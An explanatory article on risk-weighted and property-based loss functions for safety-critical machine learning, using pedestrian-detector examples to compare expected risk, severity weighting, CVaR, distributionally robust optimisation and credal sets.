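# Risk-weighted loss functions for safety-aware machine learning: property loss, expected risk and rare failures

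## Loss, risk and hypotheses in machine learning and safety engineering

A loss function assigns a number to each mistake a machine-learning system makes, and training adjusts the system to make those numbers small on average. Most common loss functions measure how wrong an output is, but not how much harm follows when somebody acts on it. A risk-weighted loss function weights each error in proportion to the harm that engineers expect from it. Such functions matter wherever a few kinds of error can injure or kill, as in driving, aviation or medicine. The subject draws on statistical learning theory and safety engineering, which define "risk" differently.

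### A detector and its training loss

A car can use a camera system to detect whether a pedestrian is ahead. To train the system, engineers collect many road images, and people mark each one "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". The image is the input and the mark is the label. Learning from such pairs is called supervised learning. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee report on the use of learned components where failures can hurt people, also uses the example of an image labelled "pedestrian".

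The model is a mathematical function that turns an image into an answer, and its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A deep neural network, the usual choice for vision, has millions or billions of parameters. During training, an algorithm compares the model's answers with the labels, computes the loss, changes the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The loss for a working detector adds up several kinds of error. The National Academies list missed objects, objects put in the wrong class, and objects placed at the wrong position. The simplest loss is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.

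What engineers want is a model that does well on the road, on images nobody has collected yet. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the standard formula. Write h for a model, x for an input, y for its correct label and ℓ for the loss. The expected risk of h is then

R(h) = E[ ℓ(h(x), y) ]

where E stands for the average over all pairs (x, y) that the world can produce, each weighted by its probability. With the 0-1 loss, R(h) is simply the probability that the model errs.

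Nobody can compute this average, because nobody knows the probabilities. What engineers have is a sample of N labelled images, and on these they can compute the empirical risk:

R_emp(h) = (1/N) × [ ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(h(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(h(x_N), y_N) ]

Empirical risk minimisation means choosing, from all the models the learner can consider, the one with the lowest average loss on the data (the empirical risk). In the early 1990s, Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* set out when this works. As data accumulate, the gap between empirical and true risk must shrink for all the candidate models together, not just for each one separately. This is because, among very many candidates, some will have a low loss on the sample by luck, and choosing the lowest loss tends to select them. When there are few data relative to the flexibility of the set of candidates, even a model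 with no training errors may have a high probability of error on new data.

Vapnik's guarantees also assume that the examples come independently from one fixed distribution and that later inputs come from the same one. But roads and cameras change, and the National Academies observe that the assumptions behind statistical guarantees of this kind do not hold in practice.

### Frequency and severity

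The formula for empirical risk gives every image the same weight, 1/N. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that this holds for the standard losses, such as cross-entropy (which penalises a model for giving the correct label a low probability) and mean squared error. These losses are higher for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one, but they depend on the distance between the model's answer and the label. Missing a child five metres ahead can therefore produce exactly the same loss as missing a pedestrian on a far pavement.

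Losses that treat all examples alike are common because they need no information beyond the labels, so the same training code works for pedestrians, cats and handwritten digits. They also suit tasks such as sorting post, where all mistakes are roughly equally bad, but they don't suit driving, where some mistakes are worse than others.

Safety engineers start from harm, which the National Academies define as injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. Safety risk is a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. This definition covers both rare, catastrophic events such as reactor meltdowns and frequent, much smaller ones such as car crashes. Safety engineers call a design safe when its risk is below a level that society tolerates in the given context. They can reduce the risk by making the harmful event less likely or less severe.

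The two notions of risk fit together more closely than their separate histories suggest. Suppose that engineers sort the situations a car meets into kinds, and that s(k) is the severity of an error in a situation of kind k. The expected harm from a model's errors is a sum over the kinds:

expected harm = Σ P(k) × P(error | k) × s(k)

P(k) is the exposure, the share of situations that are of kind k. P(error | k) is the model's error rate in such situations, the part that training can change. If every s(k) equals 1, the sum is the ordinary probability of error, which is the expected risk under the 0-1 loss. Expected risk therefore already includes exposure, because frequent situations weigh more in the average, but it does not include severity. As Abrecht and colleagues describe it, the underlying distribution captures frequency, while severity has to enter through the loss, for instance as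 a weight on each example.

An invented example shows how changing only the loss can change which model is selected. Two detectors run on the same 10,000 images. Detector A misses 40 pedestrians and raises 10 false alarms, while detector B misses 5 pedestrians and raises 60 false alarms. Under the 0-1 loss, A has an empirical risk of 0.0050 and B has 0.0065, so empirical risk minimisation selects A. A missed pedestrian is usually more harmful than a false alarm, but a false alarm can also cause harm, since a car that brakes for nothing may be hit from behind. If the loss is instead 100 for a missed pedestrian and 1 for a false alarm, A's empirical risk is 0.401 and B's is 0.056, so empirical risk minimisation selects B.

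As an alternative to weights, engineers can show the learner more copies of the severe cases or fewer of the mild ones, which Abrecht and colleagues describe as an adjusted exposure. When the loss is averaged over the sample, an image that appears 100 times has the same effect as one image with a weight of 100. So if the sample already reflects how often each case occurs on the road, weighting each image by frequency times severity would count frequency twice.

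However, the distribution has the right frequencies only if the images are a fair sample of the situations the car will meet, which is very hard to obtain for something as varied as street scenes. Abrecht and colleagues single out the tails of the distribution, which contain the rare events. Some kinds of object appear so seldom in the data that the detector may never learn to predict them as accurately as common ones. A rare event with high severity can matter as much for safety as a frequent event with low severity, but a weight of any size has no effect on a case that is absent from the sample.

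### How rare failures are in commercial aviation

Commercial aviation illustrates how rare failures can be in a mature safety-critical field. The National Academies put the fatality risk for 2022 at 0.11 per million sectors (single flights from take-off to landing). At that rate a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

The committee mistakenly attributes the figure to jets. Its source, a release by the airlines' trade association, IATA (2023), gives 0.11 for the whole industry. IATA's *Fact Sheet Safety* (2024) gives 0.11 for jets and turboprops together, and 0.03 for jets alone.

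IATA's fatality risk is an example of risk as frequency combined with severity. There were five fatal accidents among 32.2 million flights in 2022, a rate of 0.16 per million. The fatality risk is lower because IATA weights each accident by the share of people on board who died, so an accident with no survivors counts as 1 and one that kills half of those aboard counts as 0.5. Dividing the fatality risk by the fatal accident rate shows that the average fatal accident that year killed about 70% of the people on board.

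Because this calculation leaves out aircraft size, the fatality risk can fall even when more people die. Between 2021 and 2022 it fell from 0.23 to 0.11, while the number of people killed on board rose from 121 to 158, mostly because of one accident in China that killed 132 people. Whether flying became safer that year depends on which measure of severity is used. Both measures are reasonable, since a passenger choosing a flight may care about the share who die, and a government about the number.

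Such a rate is unsteady, as later years show. According to IATA (2026), the fatality risk rose from 0.06 in 2024 to 0.17 in 2025, although the number of fatal accidents only rose from seven to eight. Two accidents accounted for more than 77% of the deaths on board in 2025. A handful of events nearly tripled the severity-weighted rate even though it was based on 38.7 million flights, and developers of a new system will have far less data.

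Learned components start far from these levels. The National Academies call a 5% error rate excellent on ImageNet, a test in which a model names the object in a photograph, whereas critical subsystems have failure rates below 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The comparison is rough, since mislabeling one photograph is not a subsystem failure, and a car that misses a pedestrian in one frame may detect the same pedestrian in the next. Even so, the committee considers the gap practically impossible to close by statistical learning alone.

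### Two senses of "hypothesis"

In learning theory, a hypothesis is a candidate model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman define it as a function from inputs to outcomes, and the hypothesis space as the set of such functions from which the learner chooses. In ordinary scientific speech, a hypothesis is a claim about how the world works, such as "the shape ahead is a child" or "pedestrians on this road cross only at the lights". The terms "model hypothesis" and "world hypothesis" distinguish these meanings. A detector can be an excellent model hypothesis without being a claim about children or traffic lights.

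The word "model" has also caused confusion. Hüllermeier and Waegeman remark that some researchers use it for a whole hypothesis space and others for a single hypothesis in that space. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) finds that physicists and machine-learning researchers differ over what a model is and what is uncertain about it. In machine learning, the uncertainty is usually about the parameters after training.

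The expected risk of a model hypothesis is an average over situations, as in R(h) above, while the expected risk of a world hypothesis is the loss from acting on it, averaged over the possible truths, since the hypothesis may be false. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) sets out the decision theory, in which one multiplies the loss an action would bring under each possible truth by one's degree of belief in that truth, adds the products, and chooses the action with the smallest sum.

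Suppose a car's software assigns a probability of 99% to the hypothesis "the shape ahead is a plastic bag" and 1% to "the shape ahead is a child". Hitting a child has a loss of 1,000, braking for a bag has a loss of 1, and the other two outcomes have no loss. Driving on, which acts on the bag hypothesis, has an expected risk of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. Braking, which acts on the child hypothesis, has an expected risk of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. The car should therefore brake, even though the bag hypothesis is almost certainly true. A property loss can score either kind of hypothesis by how badly a required safety property fails when a given consequence follows.

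The weights in this second average are beliefs, so an action that is optimal under them may turn out badly if the beliefs are wrong. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that optimality in this sense implies nothing about how well the beliefs match reality. They add that it can be hard in practice to know what the loss should be.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

A probability of 1% can reflect chance, which is called aleatoric uncertainty, or lack of knowledge, which is called epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but they could look up the word in a dictionary, while no reference work would help them predict the toss. For a car, the uncertainty about whether a man standing at the kerb will step out in the next second is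 largely aleatoric. The uncertainty about whether its detector recognises people in wheelchairs at dusk is epistemic, because the engineers could find out.

In their account, lack of knowledge has two sources for a trained model. There may be too little data to identify the best model in the hypothesis space, or the space may not contain a good enough model. More data of the same sort helps only with the first problem.

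If a system must decide at once, the source of its uncertainty may make no difference to the best decision. The source matters when the system can wait, refuse to answer or collect more data. For example, a car can slow down and take more pictures, and engineers can send out a vehicle to film at dusk.

Bickford Smith and colleagues show that researchers use each of these two terms for several mathematical quantities, which are equal only in special cases, so "epistemic uncertainty" may refer to different things in different papers. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves with a small example that the common definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more data will remove, is also too simple. In the example, the labels of kind 0 inputs are coin flips, while a hidden switch, set once at random, determines the label for kind 1. All the training data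 are of kind 0. Even a billion more examples of kind 0 would leave the odds for the kind 1 label at exactly even, because they carry no information about the switch, but one example of kind 1 would remove that uncertainty altogether.

A company that films only by day is in much the same position about the night. Its uncertainty is epistemic, so information would reduce it, but that information has to come from something other than the daytime footage. Young also considers the case in which the ordinary data contain a small share of kind 1, with some noise in its labels. The uncertainty then shrinks as data accumulate, but the amount of data required is inversely proportional to that share.

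## Defining expected risk with a property loss

In learning theory, expected risk averages a loss that depends only on the model's answer and the correct label. To turn it into an average of harm, engineers have to decide which events in the world matter and how likely each one is with a given model, and use a property loss to specify how much harm each one does.

### The formula for a model hypothesis

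Let h be a model hypothesis, such as a trained pedestrian detector. A car that uses h meets something that might be a pedestrian, and some consequence c follows. The car may stop for a pedestrian, stop for nothing, rightly drive on, or drive on towards a pedestrian whom the detector has missed. The property loss L(h, c) is the cost of using h when c follows, measured against a safety property that the engineers require. "Property" here means a requirement on behaviour, such as "the car brakes for every pedestrian in its path", and has nothing to do with belongings. The expected risk of h is then

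R(h) = Σ_c P(c | h) × L(h, c)

Σ_c means "add up over all the consequences". P(c | h) is the probability that c follows in one encounter, given that the car uses h. This probability includes exposure, because a car can't miss pedestrians more often than it meets them. The listed consequences must be mutually exclusive and cover everything that can happen. If the engineers forget one, the sum leaves out its harm, however severe.

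Ordinary expected risk is the special case in which the consequence c is just the input x and label y, and L(h, c) = ℓ(h(x), y). *Advances in Machine Learning* (2025) already writes the loss as l(h, x, y), with the hypothesis as an argument, and defines risk as its average. The property loss also allows consequences beyond x and y.

A near miss shows why the loss should depend on h as well as c. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian, who jumps out of the way. If the required property is "no collisions", the loss is 0. If it is "the detector finds every pedestrian in the car's path", the loss is positive, because the detector failed and only luck prevented an injury. To assign that loss, the engineers need to know what the detector did, which they can't determine from the outcome on the road.

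The term "property loss" is uncommon. *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (Rueß, 2022), a white paper on machines that learn while acting in the world, discusses properties and risk but does not use the term in its sections on uncertainty and analysis. In that paper, a monitor checks properties while the system runs, so that another module can isolate the cause of a violation and try to recover. The check determines only whether a property is violated, whereas L(h, c) can also grade how bad the violation is.

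### Two detectors

Suppose that engineers test two detectors in 100,000 encounters each. The figures are invented, and A is the more cautious of the two.

| Per 100,000 encounters | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians | 10 | 100 |
| Needless stops | 990 | 400 |
| All errors | 1,000 | 500 |
| Harm, if a miss costs 1,000 and a needless stop 1 | 10,990 | 100,400 |

The simplest property loss is 1 if the consequence violates the property and 0 otherwise. Terms without a violation drop out of the sum, so R(h) is the probability of a violation. The ranking depends on which property the engineers choose. If the property is "the detector makes no errors", A has a risk of 0.01 and B has 0.005, so B ranks higher. If it is "the detector misses no pedestrians", A has a risk of 0.0001 and B has 0.001, so A ranks higher. Both choices are crude, because counting all errors makes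 a needless stop as bad as a missed pedestrian, and counting only misses would favour a detector that stops the car for everything.

Assigning unequal losses to the two errors avoids both problems. With a loss of 1,000 for a miss and 1 for a needless stop, A's total harm is 10 × 1,000 + 990 × 1 = 10,990, and B's is 100 × 1,000 + 400 × 1 = 100,400. B makes half as many errors as A but does about nine times as much harm. Per encounter, R(A) is about 0.11 and R(B) about 1.0.

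The figure of 1,000 is a guess, but the ranking hardly depends on it. Replacing B with A avoids 90 misses and adds 590 needless stops, or about 6.6 stops for each miss avoided. A is therefore the better detector whenever the loss for a miss is more than about 6.6 times the loss for a needless stop, which holds whether that ratio is set at 100 or a million.

This is helpful because safety engineers often rank severities without putting numbers on them. For example, they may call a missed pedestrian "catastrophic" and a needless stop "major" without specifying how many major events are as bad as one catastrophic event. To choose A, they only have to agree that the number is above 6.6.

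The totals depend more on where the car drives than the ranking does. Suppose that 10,000 of the 100,000 encounters involve a pedestrian, so that A misses 0.1% of pedestrians and B misses 1%. Near a school, where half of all encounters might involve a pedestrian, the total harm would be about 50,600 for A and 500,200 for B. A is still better, but its harm is 4.6 times what it was. The National Academies therefore describe a stricter task of keeping the risk below a chosen tolerance for every distribution of scenarios in a given range. With a tolerance of 0.2 per encounter, A would pass on the original roads but fail near the school.

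Both the ranking and the tolerance use average harm, and some researchers object to that. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), for example, calls a model unsafe if its mean error is low but its loss distribution has a heavy upper tail.

### Which outcomes count as harm, and for whom

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, gives a general definition of safety as the reduction of both the risk and the uncertainty of harmful events. In this account, every outcome has a cost that society can measure, though sometimes with difficulty, and an unwanted outcome is a harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold. Risk is the expected cost of harm when the probabilities are known. When they are unknown or only partly known, Varshney uses the term uncertainty instead.

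R(h) captures only risk, because it requires a value for P(c | h), and engineers may have no basis for one in situations their data don't cover. Varshney points out that a model's behavior in such situations depends entirely on the assumptions built into the learning method.

If a needless stop falls below the threshold for harm, it adds nothing to the loss, and the safest detector is again one that stops the car for everything. Engineers who use a threshold therefore need a separate measure of whether the car is still useful. They also need to count the needless stops that do cause harm, such as one that leads to a rear-end collision.

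Varshney observes that the harm an error does to people may depend on the input as well as on the prediction and the label, which gives a loss of the form L(x, h(x), y). For a car, the input x includes the distance to the pedestrian, so the loss can be higher when the pedestrian is close.

The costs also depend on who sets them. In Varshney's example of loan approval, applicants want to be approved whether or not they can repay. The lender wants to approve only people who are likely to repay, and society wants the system to treat protected groups fairly. The usual loss function matches the lender's view. Passengers and pedestrians might also disagree about the cost of a needless stop.

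Varshney thinks only some applications need this much care. If a streaming service picks the wrong compression level for a few seconds, nobody is harmed, and the service makes so many of these choices that the average describes its performance well. But predictions used in medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing can change people's lives, and a system may make only a few of them.

Over a small number of predictions, the average harm people suffer can be far from R(h), even if R(h) is exactly right. Detector A has an expected harm of about 0.11 per encounter. A car that uses it has a 90% chance of missing no pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. If it misses even one, its average harm over those encounters is at least 1, about nine times the expected value.

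### From a failure to its harm

A loss of the form L(x, h(x), y) has the same value for a miss that kills a pedestrian and a miss from which the pedestrian jumps clear, if the image, the answer and the label are the same. The cost of 1,000 per miss must therefore be an average over what happens next. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a single-author preprint on deciding whether to deploy AI systems, breaks such an average into factors:

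E[L_F | K] = P(F | K) × P(H | F, K) × E[S | H, F, K]

K is the whole system as configured, including its safeguards (A in the preprint, renamed here to avoid confusion with detector A). F is a failure of a stated kind in one encounter, H is the event that the failure leads to harm after the safeguards have acted, and S is the severity of that harm. The loss due to the failure, L_F, equals S if both F and H happen, and 0 otherwise. The product of the first two factors is the probability that both F and H happen, and the last factor is the average severity when they do.

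Suppose a car hits one in 20 of the pedestrians its detector misses, because the others jump clear or the driver brakes in time, and that a collision does 20,000 units of harm on average. A miss then causes an average of 0.05 × 20,000 = 1,000 units, as before. For detector A, the chain gives 0.0001 × 0.05 × 20,000 = 0.1 units per encounter, or 10,000 per 100,000 encounters. The remaining 990 units of A's harm come from needless stops.

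Engineers can reduce any of the three factors. For example, a radar that prevents half of the collisions would halve the expected loss from a miss to 500 without improving the detector. The right loss function for a detector therefore depends on the rest of the car. If fewer than about one miss in 3,050 ended in a collision, the expected loss from a miss would be less than 6.6, and detector B would become the better choice.

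Each factor needs its own evidence. Engineers can estimate P(F | K) by testing the system under realistic conditions. To estimate P(H | F, K), they must make the system fail and check whether the safeguards contain the failure. For the severity, they need data about what happens to people. The chain is true by definition once F, H and S have fixed meanings, so it cannot be used to predict anything without these estimates. Srivastava states that it is not a validated model for forecasting losses. The preprint credits the decomposition to earlier theoretical work by Srivastava and Sah, which left empirical tests for later.

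The chain works only for severities measured on a scale where ratios are meaningful, such as money, hours of outage or the number of people affected. Srivastava advises against turning ranked categories into numbers and averaging them. For labels like "major" and "catastrophic", engineers can instead report the probability of reaching a given level.

Harm can also occur without a failure. A car may brake correctly for a pedestrian and the car behind may run into it. Somebody may also misuse a system that works as designed, for instance by stepping into the road to make a car stop so that an accomplice can rob it. Srivastava calculates the expected loss from intended behaviour and from misuse separately. R(h) can include both, because c ranges over everything that can happen, but only if the property loss assigns them a nonzero value. A property loss based solely on "the car brakes for every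 pedestrian in its path" would assign the rear-end collision a loss of 0.

### A loss built from a logical requirement

A loss that is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise is hard to use in training, because training changes the parameters a little at a time and a small change usually doesn't affect the loss. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes how engineers can instead turn a logical requirement θ into a differentiable loss L(θ), whose slope the training algorithm can follow. This loss is constructed so that x satisfies θ whenever L(θ)(x) = 0.

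For example, suppose the requirement is that the braking command b, a number from 0 to 1, must be greater than 0.8 whenever a pedestrian is within 20 metres. A suitable loss in those situations is

max(0, 0.81 − b)

which means 0.81 − b if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. A command of 0.3 has a loss of 0.51 and a command of 0.7 has a loss of 0.11, so the algorithm can tell that braking harder is an improvement. The loss reaches 0 at b = 0.81, where the car meets the requirement. The extra 0.01 is a margin, without which a command of exactly 0.8 would have no loss and still break the rule. Because of the margin, a command of 0.805 meets the requirement but has a small positive loss. A loss of 0 therefore guarantees the property, while a positive loss does not prove a violation. The definition in *Safe AI* likewise promises only that zero loss implies the property.

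Rueß and Burton also explain how engineers could derive the requirement for a detector from a requirement on the whole car. They start with a set of safe states of the car and its surroundings, then work backwards through the controller, which decides how to steer and brake, to find every detector report that would lead it to keep the car in a safe state. The detector must produce one of those reports whenever the car is in a safe state. For example, if the controller brakes in the same way for any person within 30 metres, a detector that mistakes a child at 12 metres for an adult at 15 metres would still meet the requirement, although an ordinary loss would penalise the errors in both age and distance. Rueß and Burton call these initial ideas that need testing on real systems.

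Such a loss measures how far the output is from meeting the requirement, not how much harm follows. In the braking example, a command of 0.7 has the same loss whether the pedestrian is 5 or 19 metres away, and whatever the car's speed. Engineers would still have to weight this loss by severity to use it in R(h). Rueß and Burton also caution that some uncertainty about safe behaviour remains after training with such a loss, because the learning algorithm may not produce a network that meets the specification.

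### The risk of an action under uncertainty about the world

Engineers choose a detector at their desks, but a car on the road has to choose an action, such as braking or driving on. The hypotheses it weighs are world hypotheses, such as "the shape ahead is a child". The expected risk of an action a is

R(a) = Σ_h P(h | data) × Σ_c P(c | h, a) × L(h, c)

P(h | data) is the probability that the car's software assigns to hypothesis h given the data, here the camera images. P(c | h, a) is the probability that consequence c follows if h is true and the car takes action a. The inner sum is the expected loss of the action if h is true, and the outer sum averages this loss over the hypotheses. The expected risk of a world hypothesis is R(a) for the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true.

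In the earlier plastic bag example, the software gave a probability of 99% to a bag and 1% to a child, and braking always worked. Suppose instead that a braking car still hits the shape in 5% of cases. The property loss is then as follows.

| Consequence | If the shape is a child | If the shape is a bag |
|---|---|---|
| The car hits it without braking | 1,000 | 0 |
| The car brakes but still hits it | 1,000 | 1 |
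| The car brakes and stops in time | 0 | 1 |

The same consequence can have a loss of 1,000 or 0, depending on which hypothesis is true, so the loss must again be a function of both the consequence and the hypothesis. Driving on still has an expected risk of 10. Braking has an expected loss of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 if the shape is a child and 1 if it is a bag, so its expected risk is 0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.49. The car should brake because that risk is lower.

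The formula also shows how sure the car must be before it brakes. Let p be the probability that the shape is a pedestrian, and assume again that braking always works. Driving on has an expected loss of 1,000 × p, and braking has an expected loss of 1 × (1 − p). Braking is better when

1,000 × p > 1 − p, that is, when p > 1/1,001

The car should therefore brake if the probability of a pedestrian is above about 0.1%. In general, the threshold is the loss from a needless stop divided by the sum of the losses from both errors. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is one half, and the car should act on the more likely hypothesis. If braking fails to prevent 5% of collisions, the threshold rises slightly, to 1/951, because braking prevents less harm.

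Detectors A and B could be the same neural network with two thresholds. Lowering the threshold requires no new training and makes the car stop more often, which reduces misses but adds needless stops. With a loss of 1,000 for a miss and 1 for a needless stop, lowering the threshold further reduces the expected risk as long as each additional miss avoided adds fewer than 1,000 needless stops.

A threshold of 1/1,001 is of little use unless the detector's probabilities are well calibrated at that level. About one in 1,000 of the shapes to which it assigns a probability of 0.1% must be pedestrians. Good calibration at 50% or 90% doesn't help, because the car brakes in those cases anyway. If the detector assigns 0.05% to a group of shapes of which 1% are pedestrians, the car drives on with an expected loss of 10 per shape, whereas braking would have had an expected loss of 0.99. An error of less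 than one percentage point in the probability therefore makes the expected loss about ten times what it should be.

Checking calibration at this level takes many images. Among 10,000 images with a score near 0.1%, engineers should expect about 10 pedestrians but could easily find 7 or 13 by chance. To measure the rate with a typical error of 10% of its value, they need about 100 pedestrians, which requires about 100,000 images with scores in that narrow range. If the loss for a miss is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the threshold falls to 1/10,001, and the same check takes about a million images.

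## Whether average harm is the right quantity to minimise

Suppose system 1 does 1 unit of harm with probability 0.01 per case, and system 2 does 10,000 units with probability one in a million. Both have an expected risk of 0.01, so a method that minimises expected risk ranks them equally, although only system 2 can cause a catastrophe. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car, on average, does not crash. The problem also arises in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. According to *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), extreme events can make a trained system exceed a cost limit often, even when its expected cost is within that limit.

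### Averages over a finite number of cases

One common defence of minimising average harm is that it is a good policy in the long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* lists this as one of two main arguments for maximising expected utility, which is the same rule with benefits in place of harms. The other is that anyone whose preferences meet certain constraints of rationality maximises expected utility, even in a single choice.

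The example of detector A showed that the average harm over a finite number of cases can be far from the expected risk. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, call this average the operational risk and point out that it can be much larger than the expected risk, even for the best possible model.

Over 100,000 cases, system 1 does harm about 1,000 times, and its average harm almost certainly lies between 0.009 and 0.011. System 2 has a 90% chance of doing no harm. If it causes one disaster or more, its average harm over those cases is at least 0.1, ten times the expected value.

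System 2's operational risk of 0.01 is still correct as an average, but its harm is unpredictable, which matters more to some people than to others. A manufacturer whose cars meet ten billion cases a year would see about 10,000 disasters from system 2, and could predict the total well. A town that accounts for 100,000 of those cases will probably have no disaster, but may have one that it can't cope with. The long-run argument is therefore much stronger for the manufacturer than for the town.

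### Raising the severity

A defender of averages can reply that the loss function is wrong. If people consider one disaster of 10,000 units ten times as bad as 10,000 separate units of harm, engineers should give it a loss of 100,000. System 2 then has an expected risk of 0.1, ten times that of system 1, so the average reflects how much worse people consider the disaster.

The reply works if engineers know the probability of the disaster. If they have to estimate it from 100,000 cases, there is a 90% chance that they have seen no disasters. In that case, their estimate of the expected risk is 0, whatever severity they choose. If they have seen one disaster, they estimate its probability at one in 100,000 and the expected risk at 1, which is ten times too high. A larger severity increases this error.

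Majumdar and Pavone warn that engineers may keep adjusting costs until a robot seems cautious enough, which they call "cost function hacking", and that the robot may behave irrationally as a result. They propose measuring costs in money, so that the numbers keep a clear meaning. Considering only the worst possible outcome would avoid the need to tune severities, but it would also stop a car from ever driving, because any trip could end in a crash.

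### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between the average and the worst case. At level q, it is the mean loss in the worst fraction q of cases. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use an equivalent formula that suits training:

CVaR_q(L) = min over v of { v + (1/q) × E[ max(0, L − v) ] }

Here v is a threshold, and max(0, L − v) is the amount by which the loss exceeds it. For any fixed v, the expression contains only an ordinary average, so a training algorithm can adjust v together with the model's parameters. The v that minimises the expression is the value at risk, roughly the loss that only a fraction q of cases exceed.

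| Worst fraction q | CVaR of system 1 | CVaR of system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 100 |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 10,000 |

If each system does harm exactly as often as expected over a million cases, the worst 1% for each are 10,000 cases. System 1 does 1 unit of harm in each of its worst 10,000. System 2 does 10,000 units in one case and none in the rest, so its mean is also 1 unit. The worst 0.01% are only 100 cases, and the mean harm over those is 1 unit for system 1 and 100 units for system 2.

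CVaR therefore distinguishes the two systems only when q is below 1%. When q is higher, the worst fraction contains all the harm that either system does, so CVaR equals the average divided by q and ranks the systems as the average does. To give the disaster more weight, engineers have to move q towards the disaster's frequency, where they have little data.

If q is too low, however, CVaR may not distinguish between detectors that fail at different rates. In the earlier example, detector A missed 10 pedestrians in 100,000 encounters and detector B missed 100, with a loss of 1,000 for each miss. At q = 0.1%, CVaR is about 101 for A and 1,000 for B. At q = 0.01%, it is 1,000 for both, even though B misses ten times as many pedestrians, because the worst 10 encounters are all misses with either detector.

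CVaR is nevertheless a better guide than value at risk alone, as an example from Majumdar and Pavone shows. One controller produces a loss of 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Another produces a loss of 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. At q = 30%, the value at risk is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so the second looks safer. CVaR reverses the ranking because it includes the size of the losses beyond the threshold. In 2014, the Basel Committee, which sets banking standards, replaced value at risk with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk.

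Majumdar and Pavone recommend measures that satisfy six axioms. One of them requires that a system with higher costs in every outcome never counts as less risky. Value at risk fails at least one of the six. CVaR and the ordinary average both satisfy them all, so the axioms are no reason to prefer CVaR to the average.

### The worst case over a set of distributions

The average and CVaR both depend on the probabilities of the cases, which may change after deployment. Distributionally robust optimisation allows for this by considering a set U of distributions and minimising the highest expected risk that any of them gives:

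min over h of { max over Q in U of E_Q[L] }

E_Q[L] is the average loss of model hypothesis h when cases follow distribution Q. Levy and colleagues explain that CVaR is the special case in which U contains every reweighting of the original distribution that makes no case more than 1/q times as likely as before. For q = 0.01%, the limit is 10,000 times. The worst reweighting for system 2 raises the probability of the disaster from one in a million to one in a hundred, which gives an expected risk of 100, as in the table. But reweighting, too, has no effect on a disaster that is absent from the training data.

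Engineers can also define U by the situations a system may meet, as in the National Academies' task of keeping risk below a tolerance across a range of scenario distributions. For this, the committee calls for public datasets that give the severity of possible harms in each scenario. With the earlier tolerance of 0.2 per encounter, detector A passes if pedestrians are present in no more than about 19% of encounters. It could pass near a school only if the car changed its behaviour there, for instance by braking at a lower probability of a pedestrian. The committee suggests that meeting such a requirement may take methods that adapt to the distribution in real time.

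A tolerance lets engineers improve ordinary performance once the risk is low enough everywhere. Minimising the highest risk doesn't allow this, and if every detector does most harm near schools, training will concentrate on schools alone. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe an alternative in which engineers minimise the largest ratio or difference between the model's risk under each distribution and the lowest risk any model could achieve there. The ratio corresponds to a safety factor in mechanical engineering and the difference to a safety margin, both of which measure how far a structure's strength exceeds its intended load.

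### Credal sets

In distributionally robust optimisation, engineers decide how far the distribution may shift. A credal set instead contains the probability distributions that remain plausible given the data, so it shrinks as evidence accumulates.

Löhr, Hofman and colleagues combine such sets with CVaR in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, a preprint from October 2026. They keep every distribution under which the data are at least α times as likely as under the best-fitting one. For example, suppose a car has passed a stretch of road k times without crashing. The best-fitting crash probability is 0, which gives this record a probability of 1. A crash probability of p gives it (1 − p)^k. With α = 0.15, the credal set contains every p for which (1 − p)^k is at least 0.15. The largest crash probability in the set is about 85% after one passage, 21% after eight and 9%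 after twenty.

The system then chooses the action a that minimises

max over Q in the credal set of E_Q[ max(0, L(a) − v) ]

where L(a) is the loss from the action and v is the threshold from the CVaR formula. CVaR provides caution about severe outcomes whose probabilities are known, and the credal set provides caution about probabilities that are not.

Löhr and colleagues apply this to a neural network by comparing each new input with the training examples, using the network's internal representations. If few examples are similar, the credal set is large. This requires only one trained network, whereas many earlier methods train several and measure how much their predictions differ.

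In a simulated driving task, a car can reach its goal by a short route through three hazardous cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, or by a longer safe route. The short route leads to a crash on about 27% of drives, but its expected reward is 20.4, against 14 for the safe route. The number of observations of each hazardous cell ranged from 1 to 50. An agent that maximised expected reward crashed on about 27% of drives. An agent that minimised CVaR using the best-fitting probabilities also took the short route whenever the data contained no crashes. The agent that used credal sets always took the safe route and never crashed.

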